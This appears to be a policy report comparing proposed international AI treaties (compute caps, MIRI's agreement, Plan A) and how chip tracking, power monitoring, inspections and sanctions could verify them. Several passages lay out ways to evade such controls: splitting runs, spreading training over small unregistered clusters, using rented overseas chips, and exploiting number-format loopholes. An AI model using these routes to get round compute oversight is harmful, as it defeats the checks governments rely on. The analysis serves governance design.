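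The most recent proposal, Plan A, is a scenario without treaty articles. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit headed by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published it in July 2026. In the scenario, the United States and China slow AI development so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The project's announcement, *AI 2040*, presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction.

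| Clause | Compute-cap treaty | Conditional treaty | MIRI's agreement | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What states prohibit | Building, owning or using AI systems above the limit; general AI of any size | Further development of a model that evaluators judge too risky | Training above the limit; research that leads towards superintelligence | All new training for a time, then whatever governments agree to ban |
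| Limit in FLOP | 10²⁴, with regulation from 10²¹ | Evaluators decide where audits begin | 10²⁴ for new models and 10²³ for further training, with monitoring from 10²² | Zero during the pause, then case by case |
| Who can change it | A yearly conference, later a new agency | AI safety institutes | A technical body, subject to an American or Chinese veto | Governments, by bargaining |
| What is exempt | No listed uses | Nothing, not even an international laboratory | Safety tests, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other uses judged safe | Use of existing models during the pause |

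### What states would give up

The compute-cap treaty has the broadest prohibition. It would require states to prohibit the development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of civilian and military AI systems above the Moratorium Threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had passed that level by mid-2025. Some are open-weight models, which anyone can download, so a government enforcing the 2023 text would have to remove copies from private computers.

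MIRI's agreement avoids this by letting people keep using the models they have. It counts any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training, and limits post-training to 10²³ FLOP. MIRI accepts that nobody can recall the open-weight models, but thinks states can stop people from making large changes to them.

The compute-cap treaty also prohibits artificial general intelligence, regardless of training compute. It defines this as AI with human-level performance at a wide variety of intellectual tasks but provides no test for it. Governments could reasonably disagree about whether the leading models of 2026 meet the definition.

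In MIRI's agreement, superintelligence means any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could test for that safely, so under the agreement states will assume that any developer who exceeds the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. Inspectors therefore don't have to prove what the developer intended.

Even the unit of measurement can create a loophole. The compute-cap treaty defines FLOP as operations on 32-bit numbers, but developers now do most training with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, so a literal reading would exclude most of the work in a modern training run. MIRI's agreement counts either the 16-bit equivalent or the total number of operations, whichever is higher, so a developer can't lower its count by switching to shorter numbers.

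MIRI's agreement would also require states to keep any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s in a facility they have declared. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals own that many. Using 8-bit numbers and running at half their full speed, 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach the monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP and two years to reach the 10²⁴ limit.

The cluster limit works less well for existing models. At the same speed, 16 chips would reach the 10²³ limit on further training in 73 days, so somebody could download a powerful model and then break the training limit on a cluster small enough to stay undeclared. Scher and colleagues say the cluster limit may have to be lowered, for example to eight chips, but that would only extend the time to about five months.

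### Who can move the limit

Scholefield and colleagues would let AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, set the compute threshold at which oversight starts. The institutes would also decide how to count compute and whether to add other measures. Earlier proposals reviewed in the paper set thresholds for regulation ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a factor of 10,000, which helps explain this choice. But a government would have to sign the treaty without knowing which of its companies' models it would cover.

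Under the compute-cap treaty, member states would review the limit at least once a year in Geneva, but the articles on these reviews don't specify what majority could change it. An international agency would eventually take over the job, but the treaty only obliges states to negotiate in good faith over creating it.

MIRI's agreement allows the fastest changes. The head of its technical body could immediately change the training limits, the cluster size or the boundaries of forbidden research if waiting would pose a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless an Executive Council approved it. The council would begin with two members, the United States and China, each with a veto. Other states could recommend amendments but not vote on them, and an amendment would take effect for everyone once the council agreed.

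Scher and colleagues argue that requiring consensus protects the limits from short-term pressure to relax them, but it also makes the limits hard to tighten. Better algorithms allow more capable AI under any fixed ceiling, so a government that wanted this could veto every cut. A better rule would lower the ceiling on a schedule unless both members agreed to cancel a cut, so that either member's veto would keep the cut in place.

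Plan A relies on negotiation. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique on LessWrong, quotes an example from the scenario. In 2031, a Chinese company gets promising results in continual learning, which would let a model pick up new abilities while people are using it. Chinese regulators see no problem, but American regulators want a ban because safety tests assume that a model will not change after release. The two presidents bargain, threaten each other and shout until China agrees to ban the method if the United States does too.

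*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* calls this only half a deal. International agreements normally narrow the range of outcomes that governments can fight over. The World Trade Organization's dispute-settlement procedures, for example, are meant to produce results different from what the stronger side could impose. One of Plan A's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better design. They added that governments muddling through with full knowledge of each other's research would still be better than the present situation.

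That is a fair defence of a scenario, but a government deciding whether to sign would need to know how it could lose a dispute. The critic also compares the plan with nuclear deterrence, in which radar shows both sides whether missiles are in the air. For AI, the warning would come from experts who often disagree. Without an agreed trigger, each new piece of evidence starts another negotiation, so Plan A has the problem that a fire alarm is supposed to solve.

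### Who is exempt

Scher and colleagues would let the head of the technical body grant exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities judged safe. An exception could permit supervised training above 10²⁴ FLOP, or give smaller runs a presumption of approval. Either council member could veto an exception, so this version doesn't use the two-thirds vote described in the previous section.

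A more consequential exception would let an international laboratory build models that are banned for everyone else. Several proposals include such a laboratory, and Miotti and Wasil have elsewhere suggested a multinational consortium with the sole right to develop models above 10²⁴ FLOP. States might accept a limit more readily if they shared in the laboratory's results. But the laboratory could lose control of a model just as a company could, and whoever ran the laboratory would hold great power. The conditional treaty has no such exemption, and its drafters want it to cover both military and civilian models.

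### One training run under four sets of rules

Suppose a developer plans a run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP. At the speed assumed above for the 16-chip cluster, about 58 H100s could complete it in 100 days. The run would use a sixth of the compute used for DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model released in late 2024.

| Proposal | If the run creates a new model | If the run continues training an existing model |
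|---|---|---|
| Compute-cap treaty | Lawful with safeguards | Lawful only if the model's total stays within 10²⁴ |
| Conditional treaty | Depends on the institutes' threshold and the audits | The same |
| MIRI's agreement | Lawful only with American and Chinese approval | Prohibited |
| Plan A | Stopped during the pause; afterwards lawful unless governments have banned the method | The same |

Under the compute-cap treaty, the run is 500 times the Danger Threshold and half the Moratorium Threshold. The developer would have to show that it was following its government's rules, which might include secure storage, a risk assessment, a forecast of dangerous capabilities and an outside audit. The treaty sets its limits by the compute required to develop a system, which suggests that earlier training counts too. If a model had already taken 8 × 10²³ FLOP, this run would bring its total to 1.3 ×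 10²⁴, which is over the Moratorium Threshold, and the model would become illegal to own.

If the developer kept going, the government would need the treaty's emergency plans. Each government would have to show, in regular tests, that it could stop a run before or immediately after the run crossed the Moratorium Threshold. It would also need to be able to stop a dangerous model from spreading, for instance by cutting off online access. At the same speed, the developer in this example would take another 100 days to reach the limit, so a government that noticed would have time to act.

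MIRI's immediate ban would involve much closer supervision of the runs it permits. Before starting, the developer would report the run and give inspectors access to all of its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only techniques on an approved list. As a conditional alarm, the technical body could ask for copies of the partly trained model during training and order a pause if the model showed worrying capabilities.

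Spending the same amount of compute on an existing model would be illegal, because it is five times the post-training limit. MIRI's commentary presents that limit as a rule for models that predate the agreement, but the text applies it to any post-training run. Both training limits apply to each run separately, and the articles that set them contain no rule for adding up successive runs on the same model. A developer could therefore propose splitting the prohibited run into five runs of 10²³ FLOP. Inspectors could refuse, but a cumulative limit for each model would settle the question in advance.

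The outcome is hardest to predict under the conditional treaty, because it depends on where the institutes set the compute threshold for oversight. If they set it at 10²⁵ FLOP, as the European Union does, they would never examine this run. If they set it at 10²³, they would audit the model at intervals during training, and accredited auditors would check the company's security and management.

The treaty needs to say which rule applies when audits are inconclusive. Scholefield and colleagues write that the institutes should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, and also that states should pause development if the institutes determine that it does. If an institute cannot establish either, the first rule implies that training should stop and the second implies that it may continue. OpenAI's experience with its Critical threshold shows that companies do face this uncertainty.

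During Plan A's initial pause, the run could not start. After the pause, the company could go ahead if it published its methods and gave others access to the model, unless governments had agreed to ban something it was doing.

### A halt now or a halt when the alarm sounds

The main disagreement among drafters is whether states should stop when they sign or only when evidence of danger appears.

Scher and colleagues want the halt to begin immediately because nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it. They would have preferred to limit capabilities directly, but use compute as a substitute. They set the limit slightly below the level of the leading open models of 2025 because setting it too high could be fatal, whereas setting it too low would deprive people of some useful AI.

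They also argue that states have to stop before a dangerous model exists. Until then, governments only need to control training, but afterwards they would also have to control what people do with the model, which requires far more intrusive monitoring. Chips would also spread to more places, and governments that had grasped the military importance of AI might build secret data centres. These problems would make a later agreement harder to enforce, even if the alarm worked perfectly.

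Supporters of a conditional halt can reply that a treaty protects nobody until states sign it. A government that doubts the danger might reject an immediate ban but sign a conditional treaty, because it gives up little by promising to stop if evaluators find the danger. Scholefield and colleagues think people may respond only to evidence of concrete harm, so they want companies to report incidents and begin audits before a treaty exists. If the danger turns out to be distant, states will also have kept the benefits of better AI in the meantime.

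The choice between an immediate ban and a conditional treaty depends on how likely each is to get enough signatures, and how likely it is to prevent disaster if it does. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that an immediate ban has a 10 percent chance of getting enough signatures and a 90 percent chance of preventing disaster if it does, which gives it a 9 percent chance of success overall. A conditional treaty with a 40 percent chance of getting enough signatures would do better if its alarm led to a timely halt in more than 22.5 percent of cases (0.09 ÷ 0.40). If its chance of getting enough signatures were only 20 percent, the alarm would have to work in more than 45 percent of cases.

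These numbers are invented, but they show that making a treaty easier to sign can compensate for a fairly unreliable alarm. They also show that a conditional treaty could fail, since some governments would sign because they expected the alarm never to sound, or expected to dispute it if it did. Such signatures add little protection, because the hard negotiation still has to happen, with the most capable model already running.

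The evaluations are also weaker than the conditional treaty needs. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that the UK's institute has said its tests cannot certify that a system is safe. They suggest that institutes could also require safety cases showing that risks stay below a stated level, as in other dangerous industries. American nuclear regulators, for instance, aim for less than one chance in 10,000 per year of damage to a reactor's core. AI developers have no accepted way to calculate a comparable figure for loss of control.

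Plan A accepts the need for an immediate pause but doubts that a long one would hold. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, an unofficial guide, sets out the plan's two objections to a complete stop, called Plan S. The first is that treaties do not last forever. The START agreements on nuclear arms, for example, fell apart after about thirty years. If a halt on AI collapsed, the race might resume in worse political conditions. The second is that a longer halt gives a secret project more time to succeed.

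They would therefore use the first years of cooperation to develop AI slowly and in the open, with safety research keeping pace. The world would still change quickly. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, only 8 percent of Americans in the scenario do paid work by the mid-2030s.

The authors think people should prefer a full stop if the deal looks stable and building more capable AI early on would do little for safety. They think people should prefer Plan A if the deal looks unstable and more capable AI would help researchers make later systems safe. MIRI's drafters doubt that more capable AI would help in this way. They argue that early general AI may be unable to solve the alignment problem (making an AI system pursue the goals people intend), and that more capable systems might be too dangerous to use for this.

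The two camps are closer on how to begin. MIRI's paper sketches a possible six-stage path, as an illustration rather than a recommendation. The United States and China would start by making joint declarations and sharing information. They would then set up secure communication channels and notify each other of major training runs. After that, they would negotiate limits and test ways to verify them. The ban would take effect only in the fourth stage. This sequence may be realistic, but all of MIRI's arguments against waiting apply to the time spent on the first three stages.

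Governments could shorten that gap by freezing the largest training runs when they sign and negotiating the lower limits afterwards. A ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP would have restricted Anthropic little in 2026, since most of its models used less, and for the same reason it would not have prevented dangerous capabilities from appearing. But governments would learn to enforce a limit before they had to rely on a stricter one. The treaty should also make a pause the default when evaluators cannot rule out that a model has crossed a danger threshold, because a conditional halt is of little use if developers can continue whenever there is doubt.

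### Forbidden research

MIRI's drafters call restrictions on research controversial and normally a bad idea. They include the restrictions because better methods would gradually make a limit on compute alone ineffective.

Sudden discoveries worry them more than steady progress. By one estimate they cite, the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress. After another such discovery, the run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP could produce a model that would take 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP today, well over the limit. A different approach to AI might not need specialised chips, in which case data-centre inspections would not detect it.

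Article VIII of the agreement by Scher and colleagues restricts four kinds of research:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly increase its capabilities towards superintelligence or dramatically reduce the compute it needs
- methods for training across scattered computers, if they would let developers avoid monitored facilities, and methods designed to evade the compute limits
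- advances in manufacturing AI chips or their components
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The technical body would classify each restricted activity as controlled or prohibited. Researchers could continue controlled work under monitoring. States would have to stop prohibited work and could not assist it, including through funding, teaching or publication. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted as long as it did not advance general capabilities.

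The obvious objection is that this wording is too vague to obey. It doesn't quantify "significantly" or "dramatically", and a researcher often cannot know how much a method will help before trying it. The purpose of the research is also a poor guide, because someone who finds a more efficient way to train a model on medical scans may have found a more efficient way to train every model. This vagueness might lead a cautious university to abandon harmless projects and could let a determined company relabel forbidden ones.

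The drafters propose a permanent office to interpret the rule. Researchers could ask it whether a project was allowed, and it could revise the categories as the field changed. The drafters compare this office with the American agency that decides which nuclear information is secret. Under a 1946 law, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone produces it, even if that person has no connection with the government.

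This precedent has two weaknesses. First, the courts haven't settled whether this law violates the constitutional right to free speech. In 1979 the US government tried to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. Second, the law dates from a time when few people outside government knew how to build a nuclear bomb, whereas the methods of machine learning are in textbooks and free courses all over the world.

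The 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on voluntary guidelines for combining DNA from different organisms, is a better precedent for cooperation from scientists. The guidelines ruled out some experiments as too dangerous, such as cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms. However, those biologists helped write the rules and could continue most of their work, while many AI researchers would lose their main line of research under the treaty.

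### Whether anyone could enforce it

A ban on algorithm research also looks impossible to enforce, since a researcher can do it with a notebook. Scher and colleagues reply that few people do the research that matters. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, of whom only some hundreds are critical to building the most advanced models. Under their proposal, each country would have an agency that kept in touch with researchers working near the banned areas and punished violations. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

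The drafters also expect most researchers to obey, because they want legal jobs and the respect of their colleagues. A state could do much to stop the research by ending its funding and publication. It could also pay researchers to do other work, as Western governments did with former Soviet weapons scientists in the 1990s.

These measures would probably disrupt any large programme but would work less well against a small one. The drafters concede that a few people with ordinary computers could pursue a new approach to AI. The group to watch is also less clearly defined than the figure of 5,000 suggests. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and the paper estimates that millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI.

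Developments since 2025 have created a larger gap. MIRI's agreement lets people keep running existing models, on the assumption, made in August 2025, that these models could do little to bring superintelligence closer. By October 2026, METR had found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and attributed most of the increase to AI. A company could take its human researchers off forbidden methods and have its existing models do the work instead.

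A treaty signed now would also have to restrict the use of existing models for AI research. Inspectors who check only whether chips are training or running a model would miss such use. Enforcing the restriction would require examining what the models were working on, which is the intrusive monitoring that an early halt was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Publishing research instead of banning it

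Plan A takes almost the opposite approach. It would require companies to publish their research, and it would mainly regulate what they do with large clusters of chips. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* that companies should reveal "everything but the model weights", so that outsiders could check their work. If governments disliked a method a company had disclosed, they would discuss it and perhaps agree to ban it.

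This way, governments don't have to define forbidden research in advance, and they can judge an actual result instead of guessing where a project might lead. It also makes a company's safety claims easier to test. However, everyone learns about a dangerous method before anyone can ban it. In the continual-learning example, the scenario describes the discovery as a huge gift to covert projects. A limit on large clusters would then offer less protection, because a published method might let a much smaller cluster do the same work.

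Neither approach gives researchers a clear rule they can apply in their daily work. The most workable part of MIRI's approach is the list of approved techniques, because inspectors can see the training runs it applies to and can spot an unfamiliar method whatever the developer says it is for. A treaty could extend this by limiting the compute that each organisation uses for experiments to improve general-purpose AI, whether people or AI systems run them. Companies would still argue about which experiments count, as they would under Westover and Sheffield's definition of capabilities work, but auditors would at least have records to examine.

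Such a rule would leave small-scale and theoretical work largely unregulated. States could require researchers to report large efficiency gains from that work confidentially to the technical body before publishing. MIRI's draft already calls for secure channels to report accidental discoveries. A few dangerous ideas would still get out, so the limits on training and clusters would need enough margin to remain effective after at least one discovery as large as the transformer. If the danger level were 10²⁴ FLOP, for example, a sevenfold margin would put the limit at about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP.

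## Verifying and enforcing a limit

A limit on AI training protects a state only if that state can tell whether others are complying. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides verification into three tasks: tracking new AI chips, finding existing undeclared chips, and preventing forbidden training on declared chips. It compares eight proposals and finds that most of their measures concern declared chips, although locating undeclared ones is likely to be the first task to become impossible as dangerous AI needs less computing power.

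| Method | What it would detect | What it would miss | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking chip production and sales | New chips that never reach a registered site | Chips sold before tracking began | Export controls exist; full tracking is only proposed |
| Register of data centres | Differences between what a state declares and what inspectors find | Sites left off the register | Proposed |
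| Satellite, power and network data | Large sites and unusually steady electricity use | Small sites that resemble ordinary buildings | The tools exist; their use for an AI treaty is proposed |
| On-site inspection | Missing or extra chips, and tampering | Sites that inspectors have no reason or no right to visit | Routine for nuclear and chemical sites; proposed for AI |
| Checks of what chips are computing | Forbidden training at a registered site | Work on unregistered chips | Partly at the research stage |
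| Whistleblowers | Secret projects, including military ones | Projects with few people, all of them loyal | Some legal protection exists, but no AI treaty provides any |

### From the factory to the register

New chips are the easiest to track because so few companies can make them. ASML alone makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors, and three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use. Inspectors at these companies' plants could follow each chip until it was installed in a registered data centre. Under MIRI's draft agreement, any plant whose output inspectors could not track would have to stop making AI chips. Scher and colleagues note that China complicates this by building its own supply chain.

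Chips already sold are a bigger problem. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Further work could probably trace much of the rest, but they expect about a million to remain unaccounted for. Locating chips is also harder than identifying their owners. Epoch AI has identified the buildings that house 15 percent of the chips, though it looked only for large sites.

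MIRI's draft would give states 120 days to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. They would list the location and type of the chips, update the list every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any. Inspectors would also watch the destruction of broken chips, so that nobody could report a working chip as broken. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests borrowing a practice from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check the designs of nuclear facilities. Similar checks could help ensure that a registered data centre has no hidden rooms.

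### How much a cluster can compute

Sixteen H100s, each running at the speed assumed earlier of 40 percent of about 10¹⁵ operations per second, deliver 16 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵ = 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. They would take about 18 days to perform 10²² FLOP, the threshold at which monitoring starts under MIRI's draft, and about five years to reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴. The times in the previous section are shorter because MIRI's assumptions make the chips about two and a half times as fast.

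| Number of H100s | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 495 years |
| 100 | 3 days | 9.5 months | 79 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | 9.5 months |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 29 days |

A single cluster of 16 chips is poorly suited to breaking the limit, but an unregistered cluster of 1,000 could break it in a month. A million chips might remain unaccounted for, so even a register that covered 99 percent of the world's chips could leave enough outside it for many forbidden runs.

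Small clusters matter because several of them may be able to train one model together, and because each becomes more useful as algorithms improve. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. With today's algorithms, 16 chips would take five years to train a 10²⁴ FLOP model. At the lowest rate of improvement, they could match that model in less than seven months if they started two years from now. At the highest rate, they could match it in a month if they started one year from now.

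### Satellites and electricity meters

A large data centre's cooling equipment can make it recognisable in satellite images. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and has cooling towers that look out of place on such a small building. A site with 1,000 H100s needs only chillers like those on hospitals and hotels, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore think detection gets much harder below 10,000 H100s.

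That figure rests on one open study, in which an automated classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better. But a state might try to hide a site, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a concealed cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. Even the smallest site that satellites can reliably find could exceed the 10²⁴ limit in three days.

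Electricity records can reveal much smaller sites. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) estimates that 16 H100s and their cooling draw about 26 kilowatts, about as much as 20 American homes. They draw this power day and night, whereas most businesses use far less when closed. Among 796 metered buildings that averaged at least 50 kilowatts, only six had comparably steady use, so an inspector could visit each such site.

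Utilities already search for hidden loads of this size. Sacramento's utility gave police lists of customers who averaged more than 3.8 kilowatts, mainly to find cannabis growers. In British Columbia, the utility compared the power entering local lines with the power its customers' meters recorded, and eventually cut cannabis growers' electricity theft by more than 80 percent.

Electricity meters are less informative at sites that use a lot of power, because an extra 26 kilowatts does not stand out. Parshall counts about 235,000 such sites in the United States and calculates how many of them inspectors would have to visit at random. If someone spread a run of 10²⁶ FLOP over about 130 clusters of 16 chips, fewer than 3,000 visits a year would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one cluster within two years. American workplace safety inspectors already make about 30,000 visits a year.

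Random inspection is a good defence against very large secret runs but a weak one against runs that barely exceed MIRI's limit. Three clusters of 16 chips could together reach 10²⁴ FLOP in under two years. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, inspectors would have to visit 63 percent of the sites (1 − 0.05^(1/3)), or about 74,000 a year.

Parshall's estimates also assume that inspectors can trust the meters and that the chips run on power from the public grid. The first assumption is reasonable for a government looking for lawbreakers at home, but a foreign government that suspects the state itself of breaking the limit would want its own instruments.

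Power readings may also show whether a data centre is training AI. During training, the chips repeat the same cycle of work together, so their power use rises and falls in a rhythm. This rhythm is the closest AI equivalent to the seismic signal from a nuclear test. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method for detecting it with a meter that takes at least two readings a second. In simulated data centres, the method detected at least 96 percent of training runs that the operator did not try to hide, with a false alarm rate of 1 percent. At that rate, inspectors checking 1,000 compliant data centres would have about ten false alarms to follow up in each round.

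### Inspecting sites and chips

At registered data centres, inspectors could count the chips, install tamper-proof cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to see whether it gives the declared results. They could also limit the speed of the connections between chips, because training currently needs much faster connections than running a finished model.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) write that many of the ideal technical checks are not yet feasible, but that physical access can often substitute for them. For example, chips that securely report their own activity would let inspectors work remotely. Scher and colleagues expect developing chips that can withstand tampering by a competent state to take two to five years. Until then, inspectors would have to work on site. If they still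 could not tell what the chips were doing, MIRI's draft would require the owner to switch the chips off and inspectors to check that they stayed off.

The IAEA provides a precedent for inspection on this scale. It monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities, using over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Military data centres would be harder to inspect, since a state might refuse to let a rival's inspectors in. MIRI's draft would rely more on automated checks there, which would give less certainty about the sites where a secret government project is most likely.

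MIRI's draft provides for challenge inspections of sites outside the register. A state would have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. Twenty random visits would have about a 1 percent chance of finding any of the 130 clusters in Parshall's example, so inspectors would need a good reason to suspect a particular site.

Each challenge inspection would also need the Executive Council's unanimous approval, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the drafters used as a model, has a better rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that convention's council vote against it.

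### People who know

Whistleblowers can provide the reason to suspect a site. They can reveal a project inside a building that satellites cannot see into. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that they could remain useful even if developers spread training over many small clusters. Spreading out the chips may require more people. Parshall estimates that each cluster of 16 chips needs a technician about once a year, so 130 clusters would occupy one or two people full-time. Electricians and building staff might also notice something unusual.

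Suppose each person who knows about a violation has an independent 2 percent chance of reporting it in any year. If 50 people know, the chance that at least one of them reports it within two years is 87 percent (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). If only five know, the chance is 18 percent. These numbers are invented, and a government can make reports less likely by selecting loyal people and frightening them. Still, the example suggests that whistleblowers are a better safeguard against a large programme than against a small one.

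MIRI's draft would forbid retaliation against whistleblowers, cancel confidentiality agreements that prevented them from reporting violations, and offer them and their families asylum. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has no such protections. European law already protects people who report breaches of the EU's AI Act, but someone who exposes a secret state project might need to move to another country as well as find a new job.

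### How governments could lose the ability to stop

All these methods depend on conditions that may not last. In *The Closing Window* (August 2026), Barnett, who also co-wrote MIRI's draft agreement, describes 15 developments that would prevent governments from restraining AI if they later decided they had to. Barnett also judges how easily governments could reverse each one.

| Type of development | Examples | Can governments reverse it? |
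|---|---|---|
| Loss of control over hardware | Too many untracked chips; chip production spreads to more companies | With difficulty |
| Training limits stop working | Training spreads across small clusters | With difficulty |
| Training limits stop working | Algorithms keep improving; a new approach needs far less compute | Almost impossible |
| Dangerous models exist | A developer trains or releases one | Almost impossible |
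| Political obstacles | States refuse inspections; AI companies gain influence | Yes |
| Political obstacles | Society comes to depend on AI | With difficulty |

Training a dangerous model is on the list even if nobody releases it. A frontier model might need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but only a few to run. The largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training also produces many copies, so a government that deleted them all would have no way to prove it to a rival.

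This supports MIRI's argument for stopping before a dangerous model exists, because an alarm triggered by a model's capabilities may come too late. Barnett adds that nobody knows where the points of no return are, and that people may recognise one only after passing it.

*The Closing Window* recommends five measures that would keep the option open without halting AI development:

- finding existing chips, fitting new ones with location tracking, and encouraging small users to rent computing power instead of buying chips
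- keeping chip production concentrated, partly through export controls on manufacturing equipment
- paying for research on ways to monitor chips, or requiring manufacturers to develop them
- requiring AI companies to report capabilities, incidents and stocks of hardware
- starting exchanges of information between the United States and China

The ratings in the table are Barnett's judgements, and *The Closing Window* does not estimate when any of these developments will become irreversible. But the measures would be useful for a conditional treaty as well as for an immediate ban, and governments can begin most of them alone. One drawback is that if small users had to rent, the largest cloud companies would gain even more control over who can use AI.

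### Progress without a physical trace

The strongest technical objection to controlling chips is that a better algorithm makes every unregistered chip more useful. Such an algorithm can be a few pages of text, which satellites and electricity meters cannot detect.

Supporters of chip controls can reply that researchers still have to test their ideas. A method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, so a developer has to test it at large scale before relying on it. Those tests require many chips, which inspectors can monitor.

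That reply is right about the last steps of development but underestimates what people can discover on small clusters. *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, estimated that training its larger model took 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Sixteen H100s could do that in about an hour. Controlling large clusters would therefore make it harder to turn an idea into a dangerous model, but would not prevent someone from having the idea. Barnett thinks governments would need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

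Large training runs may also become harder to detect. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports research showing that developers can train large models across separate sites with a hundredth of the usual connection speed. According to the paper, governments could lose the ability to detect frontier training within a decade if these methods keep improving. It is still unclear whether the methods can keep up with the frontier, and spreading a run over more sites gives inspectors more places to find it. But a treaty that relied only on recognising large buildings would probably not stay effective for long.

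### Rented computing power

A company can train a model on rented chips in another country. A Chinese company, for instance, can send its training code over the internet to American-designed chips in a third country. Inspectors who searched only China would not find those chips.

The United States adopted a rule on remote access to advanced chips in November 2026. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that administers export controls, said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions on American technology. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule took effect on 19 November. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent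 company in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already provide this much must obtain a licence within 90 days to continue.

The rule measures computing power in total processing performance and sets the threshold at 12 million. An H100 counts for 15,824, so the threshold is about 758 H100s. Linked data centres count as one, so a company can't avoid the rule by renting smaller amounts in several connected buildings. At 40 percent of full speed, 758 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 38 days. The threshold is therefore much too high to enforce MIRI's limit, though it would seriously restrict a company that wanted to train at the frontier.

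The rule is also one-sided, since American companies can rent as much as they like. A treaty would have to cover customers from every country. MIRI's draft does this by requiring monitoring of the chips wherever they are, so the host country's inspectors would check a rented cluster regardless of who was using it.

### Sanctions and chip cut-offs

Detection deters a violation only if something happens afterwards. Parshall gives a simple condition from the theory of inspections. A rational violator will cheat if

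probability of being caught < gain ÷ (gain + penalty).

If the gain from cheating equals the penalty, a 50 percent chance of being caught is enough to deter it. If the gain is 19 times the penalty, the chance must be at least 95 percent. A government that believed superintelligence would let it dominate its rivals might consider the gain so large that no realistic inspection system could deter it. Other states would then need to impose a very severe penalty or make sure the project could not succeed.

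MIRI's draft starts with milder measures. A state accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the council found a violation, it could impose closer monitoring, make the state give up chips or call for sanctions. These deadlines are quick by diplomatic standards, but 10,000 unregistered H100s could complete a forbidden run in three days. The accused state should therefore have to switch off the suspected chips while it prepares its answer. Here too, the United States or China could veto a finding against itself.

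Members would deal with countries outside the treaty mainly by cutting off their supply. They would normally refuse to sell these countries AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and could also stop renting them computing power. Members would keep their own access, which gives other countries a reason to join. A cut-off works best before a country has many chips, because it doesn't remove the ones already delivered. Those typically last a few years, far longer than a forbidden run would take.

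If these measures failed, MIRI's draft would allow members to take "Protective Actions" against any country, including one that never signed. These could include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. Members could use them only as a last resort, and would have to explain them publicly and state what would end them. They could not use them as a pretext for taking territory or replacing a government. The draft justifies these actions as self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. But that article refers to an armed attack, and many governments would deny that training a model is one.

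### Deterrence by sabotage

Another proposal relies on the threat of sabotage, which needs no treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could begin with spying and covert interference, then escalate to open cyberattacks and, if necessary, physical attacks on data centres. Each state would hold back because it expected its rivals to stop it.

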